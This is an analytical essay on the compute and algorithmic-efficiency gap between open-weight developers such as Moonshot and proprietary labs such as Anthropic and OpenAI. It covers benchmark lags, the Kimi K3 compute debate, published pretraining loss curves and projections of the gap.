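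Results from real use support the same conclusion. Agent Arena ranks models by what happens in users' own sessions, such as whether users confirm that a task is finished, complain, or have to correct the model. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall. Its score was based on more than 17,500 sessions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, by contrast, it scored 65.7 per cent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 57.9. Nesov had predicted in July that K3 would fall short of Opus on agent tasks that Moonshot could not train it for thoroughly, and users' varied requests are tasks of that kind.

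Some biases instead make the measured gap larger. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not search for their best settings. In the cybersecurity tests of GLM-5.2 and K3, the American models also ran without the safeguards that block many requests from ordinary customers. That is right for comparing capability, but the gap customers encounter can be smaller.

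#### Models that the public can't use

Measured lags compare release dates, but a proprietary developer may finish a model long before it sells access. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates that more thorough safety testing at American companies could add another month to the true lag.

When K3 was released, stronger models were also close to completion. Fable 5 led public models in July with an ECI score of 160. By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing the top position. K3's gap to the frontier had more than doubled in three months, from 4.5 points to over 10.

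A forward-looking lag captures this better because it measures how long open-weight developers need to reach today's best score. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's ECI level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. With g between 12 and 40, 11 months corresponds to a factor of 10 to 29, not far below the 35 calculated for Mythos 5.

On Artificial Analysis's index, the lag was much shorter. Fable 5's score dates from early June, according to Raschka's figures, and K3.1 Pro had passed it by the time Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Five months corresponds to a factor of only 3 to 5 in effective compute. Because Moonshot passed Fable 5 by adding post-training to a model it already had, that factor is weak evidence of how much pretraining compute K3 would need to match Fable 5.

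## Judging when efficiency can make up for less compute

Better methods narrow a compute gap only if the developer with less compute gains more from them than its rival does. Calling the developer with more compute the leader and the other the follower,

effective gap = (leader's raw compute / follower's raw compute) × (leader's multiplier / follower's multiplier)

Suppose the leader trains with 1e26 FLOP and the follower with 1e25, and a new method makes training three times as efficient.

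| Who has the method | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1e26 | 1e25 | 10 |
| Both | 3e26 | 3e25 | 10 |
| Only the follower | 1e26 | 3e25 | 3.3 |
| Only the leader | 3e26 | 1e25 | 30 |

An efficiency gain that both developers share still helps the follower, which can now use less compute to build a model that once required 3e25 FLOP. But the gain also raises the leader's effective compute by the same factor. If an open-weight model matches a year-old proprietary one with a tenth of the compute, that is therefore good evidence of general progress but weak evidence that its developer is more efficient than its rivals are today.

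### Company budgets and the case for the leader

Anson Ho applies this condition in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He starts from a company's total compute spending, which is much larger than the cost of its biggest training run. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent more still. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai also spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still had to pay for research despite copying others.

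Developers use experiments to find better methods and to check that a method still works in a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer can test ten times as many ideas, or the same ideas at a larger scale.

Ho doubts that followers innovate faster. They have a reason to take risks, since they lose less from a failed run than a leader would, and DeepSeek invented GRPO and a widely used way to compress the memory of earlier tokens. But modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

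Efficiency gains that grow with scale favour the developer with more compute, even when both sides know the method. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the older LSTM grew about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If two developers with a tenfold difference in raw compute both adopted a method that scaled like this, the effective gap between them would be 24-fold. Nobody has shown that a recent method scales so steeply, although the fitted formula for sparsity also suggests gains that grow with scale.

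Followers can sometimes copy new methods quickly. Despite limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But leaders can also copy followers, and copying always takes time. Ho points out that a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. The formula that converts a lag into a compute factor also applies to this delay, if g is the yearly gain in efficiency alone. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a three-month delay leaves the follower behind by a factor of 1.8, and a six-month delay by a factor of 3.2. If it improves threefold, the factors are 1.3 and 1.7. These factors don't include the difference in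 raw compute.

Training on a rival's outputs is the only method that clearly helps the follower more than the leader. Ho guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold, but less than tenfold. He concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier, but he does not rule it out, because another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change the result. His spending figures cover MiniMax and Z.ai, so they can't be used to estimate how far behind Moonshot or DeepSeek is.

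### The case for the follower

Total compute overstates the follower's disadvantage in research if the leader needs a larger share of its chips to serve customers. Nathan Lambert makes this argument in his newsletter Interconnects about Chinese laboratories, which could put more of their compute into training because AI use took off later in China. For example, if a leader with ten times the compute uses half of it for research and training, and the follower uses 80 per cent, the gap in research compute is only 6.3-fold. The follower's advantage shrinks as its models become popular and it needs more compute to serve customers. After Moonshot released K3, demand was so high that the company had to pause new subscriptions.

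Published methods also spread quickly. Academic researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, a layer with a fixed-size memory, in late 2024. Moonshot developed it into Kimi Delta Attention, which was part of K3 by mid-2026. But Alibaba's latest Qwen models and Olmo Hybrid, from an American institute, use related layers too, so everyone shares this gain.

Lambert's stronger argument is that catching up costs less than leading. American laboratories pay to try large changes that may fail, while a follower knows which ones worked. He notes that Chinese developers have raised orders of magnitude less capital, and he thinks K3 should make people consider it more likely that China will take the lead. His explanation partly weakens that conclusion, because a developer that takes the lead has nobody to follow and must pay for its own failed attempts.

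Cloutier and colleagues at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight developers took to match the first proprietary model of each era. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which opened the reasoning era. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues describe this as a consistent halving from one era to the next. With only three eras, the result depends heavily on which model is chosen as the start of each. GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months, and if that pair is used for the current era instead, the time fell by less than a third.

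These times can serve as upper estimates of the copying delay, because they also include any time the follower lost by having less compute. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a delay of 4.8 months puts the follower behind by a factor of 2.5 in efficiency, and a delay of 8.5 months by a factor of 5.1.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Within days Moonshot, a company of about 300 people, released K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports the debate that followed. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that American export controls and the investment in giant data centres both assume that computing power determines capability. In her view, a small laboratory with good judgement can train a frontier model on far less compute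 than its rivals use, though running that model for customers may still be too expensive. She said Moonshot built its infrastructure software, Mooncake, because it had too few chips.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, largely agreed. He said a very talented team and strong research on reinforcement learning, architecture and data had made up for much of the compute deficit. But he added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China, so the deficit may be smaller than outsiders think.

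K3 did not refute the original sentence, which was about the frontier itself, because it was about level with Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A better test of Somaia's claim would be a published FLOP total for K3 far below that of an equally capable American model, with capability measured on tests that Moonshot could not have prepared for. Evidence that Moonshot had rented a large cluster abroad would support Patel's point. If the gap widened as new American data centres came into use, that would support the view that compute decides the matter. The most direct evidence is missing because Moonshot has published neither a token count nor chip-hours for K3.

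The source of K3's efficiency gain matters as much as the size of the gain. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thinks distillation alone can't explain the results. If he is right, much of the gain came from Moonshot's own methods. That is to Moonshot's credit, but rivals can adopt the architectural methods because the company published them. Anthropic would have found it harder to benefit from a gain that came from distilling Claude.

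### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and some much less. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish acknowledged that laboratories keep such figures secret for competitive reasons and that publishing them has a downside. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, adds that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes post-training.

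This changes the comparison between K3 and Opus 4.8, which relied on Vladimir Nesov's guess of 3e26 FLOP. Nesov lowered his estimates in the same discussion and now thinks the Opus 4 series may have about 450 billion active parameters and about 60 training tokens per active parameter. The table applies the 6ND rule to these numbers and keeps the sparsity multiplier of 2.2 from his earlier guess.

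| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Raw compute | 3e26 | 7.3e25 |
| Effective compute | 6.6e26 | 1.6e26 |
| Effective compute relative to K3 | 6 | 1.5 |

The revised ratio agrees much better with benchmarks, on which K3 and Opus were close. It also makes K3 less remarkable, because at a central estimate of 2e25 FLOP, K3 used about a quarter of Opus's raw compute rather than a fifteenth. K3's greater sparsity would account for most of that fourfold gap.

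McCandlish's statement covers "most" models, and Nesov notes that the Mythos and Fable models may well exceed 1e26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 may too. He considers a figure of 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5. With the multiplier of 3 that he assumed for Mythos 5, Fable 5's effective compute would be 9e26 FLOP, about eight times K3's.

If Anthropic has far more compute than its Chinese rivals but trains most of its models with less than 1e26 FLOP, it must use the rest of its compute elsewhere. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises an essay in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, partly explains where. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 1e26 FLOP, because algorithms are improving so quickly. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments,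 synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. A small final run can therefore depend on a very large amount of research compute. Someone who compares only final runs would credit Anthropic with efficiency but overlook the research compute behind it.

### How secrecy reverses the direction

Moonshot and DeepSeek describe their architectures and optimisers in public reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can use anything in those reports but don't have to publish their own findings. A method that one of them keeps secret is available only to that developer until someone leaks or rediscovers it.

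Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's raw compute, and the follower finds a 2.5-fold efficiency gain, the size Moonshot claims for K3 over K2. If the follower keeps the gain private, the gap in effective compute falls to fourfold. If the follower publishes it and the leader adopts it, the gap returns to tenfold. If the leader also has a secret threefold gain, the gap grows to thirtyfold, even though the follower's own training has become more efficient.

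McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but concedes that it has no access to their figures. The belief is plausible for a company with a large experiment budget, though without those figures it is still an opinion.

Open-weight developers also keep secrets, most importantly their training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. They measured this at 1e19 FLOP with fairly easy tests, so the split could be different at the scale of K3. If data also matters more than recipes at that scale, Moonshot disclosed only the smaller part of its advantage in its report. Money could then matter more than ingenuity,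 because Lambert puts Anthropic's spending on data in the billions of dollars and describes China's data industry as still emerging.

Holding back a model also protects it from distillation, because rivals can't query it to train on its answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in August 2026 with a pretraining loss of 0.248, it already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238. By November it had an internal model at 0.225, while Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale, was at 0.237.

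### Are proprietary developers now gaining faster?

OpenAI supplied the first direct evidence on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He did so even though he expected competitors to learn where OpenAI stands. The loss was measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not trained on. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732.

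METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as 4 to 10 times. Under the usual scaling law, steady growth in effective compute lowers the loss ever more slowly. OpenAI's effective compute must therefore have grown much faster than before, unless the measurement is wrong.

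We can't tell from the record how much of this was efficiency. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which we would need to estimate the multiplier. Even converting the loss into effective compute is guesswork. On the baseline curve that Moonshot fitted to small models, loss is proportional to C^(−0.057), where C is training compute. If the same exponent applied to loss on OpenAI's code, the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.761 would correspond to 20 times as much effective compute. With twice the exponent it would be 4.5 times, and with half the exponent more than 400 times.

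In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation than a sudden rise in the pace of research, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated improvements to compute it had not been using for pretraining. This fits the earlier record, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 despite the almost three years between them. If this explanation is right, the factor of 7 is high partly because earlier progress was slow, and the recent rate will not last.

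Mowshowitz also lists doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss per token, and the held-out text is a small sample. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

Anthropic's record, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on the same day as McCandlish's announcement, points to a milder acceleration. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the internal model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times as fast. The two companies use different test text, so their losses can't be compared directly.

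Nesov guesses that new methods made proprietary developers' pretraining about three times as efficient in 2026. Moonshot reported a 2.5-fold gain from K2 to K3, over roughly a year. Both numbers are too uncertain to be evidence that either side is improving faster. OpenAI could make a more direct comparison by scoring an open-weight pretrained model, such as DeepSeek-V3, on the same code as its own models. It would have to measure loss per character, since the tokenizers differ.

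Faster progress in pretraining may also leave the capability gap unchanged. Kaplan's first objection to measuring progress by loss is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR likewise found no acceleration in the ECI comparable to the acceleration in OpenAI's loss. Proprietary developers may be gaining pretraining efficiency faster than open-weight ones, but the published data can't establish this.

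### Projecting the gap

A forecast needs growth rates for both raw compute and efficiency on each side. The new gap is the old one multiplied by the leader's growth in effective compute and divided by the follower's. The table starts from a tenfold gap in effective compute and uses invented but plausible rates. The last column converts the gap into the time the frontier needed to grow by that factor, assuming it had been growing at the leader's rate for some time.

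| Scenario | Leader's compute × efficiency | Follower's compute × efficiency | Gap after a year | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal growth | 4 × 3 | 4 × 3 | 10 | 11 months |
| Follower keeps an extra twofold gain private | 4 × 3 | 4 × 6 | 5 | 8 months |
| Follower short of chips | 4 × 3 | 2 × 3 | 20 | 14 months |
| Follower short of chips, leader keeps an extra twofold gain secret | 4 × 6 | 2 × 3 | 40 | 14 months |

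The last two rows have nearly the same lag, although one has twice the compute gap of the other. When the frontier moves faster, the same number of months corresponds to a larger gap. The gap in effective compute can therefore grow while the lag stays stable, so forecasters should project the gap before converting it into months.

Each developer's efficiency rate should be measured at the scale at which it trains. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old methods would take 1e26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3. It then tests the new methods at 1e25 FLOP and finds that the old methods would need 2.5e25 to match them, a gain of only 2.5. A follower that still trains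 at 1e25 FLOP should expect the lower figure. Davidson, who was writing about a different forecast, wants companies to publish the results of such tests.

The assumption about chip supply is the most likely to fail first, because a change in export rules or access to rented chips can alter a follower's compute much faster than research can alter its efficiency. In April 2026, Ho expected American developers to get data centres with millions of chips each, while export controls and weak domestic production held Chinese developers back. Smuggling and renting chips could offset some of this. He thought the compute gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years and was unsure what would happen after that. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

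A constant copying delay is less safe to assume than it used to be, because developers increasingly use their own models for research. OpenAI reports that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. If the companies that build the best agents keep them in-house, followers can't copy the advantage those agents provide. Forecasts for open-weight models also depend on which developers keep publishing their weights. Alibaba and Meta have both wavered, and if Moonshot stopped, the open-weight lag would jump even if no one's compute changed.

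The leaders may also slow down by choice. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov expects that run to start in January 2027 and guesses it will use about 1.5e27 FLOP, roughly 75 times the central estimate for K3.
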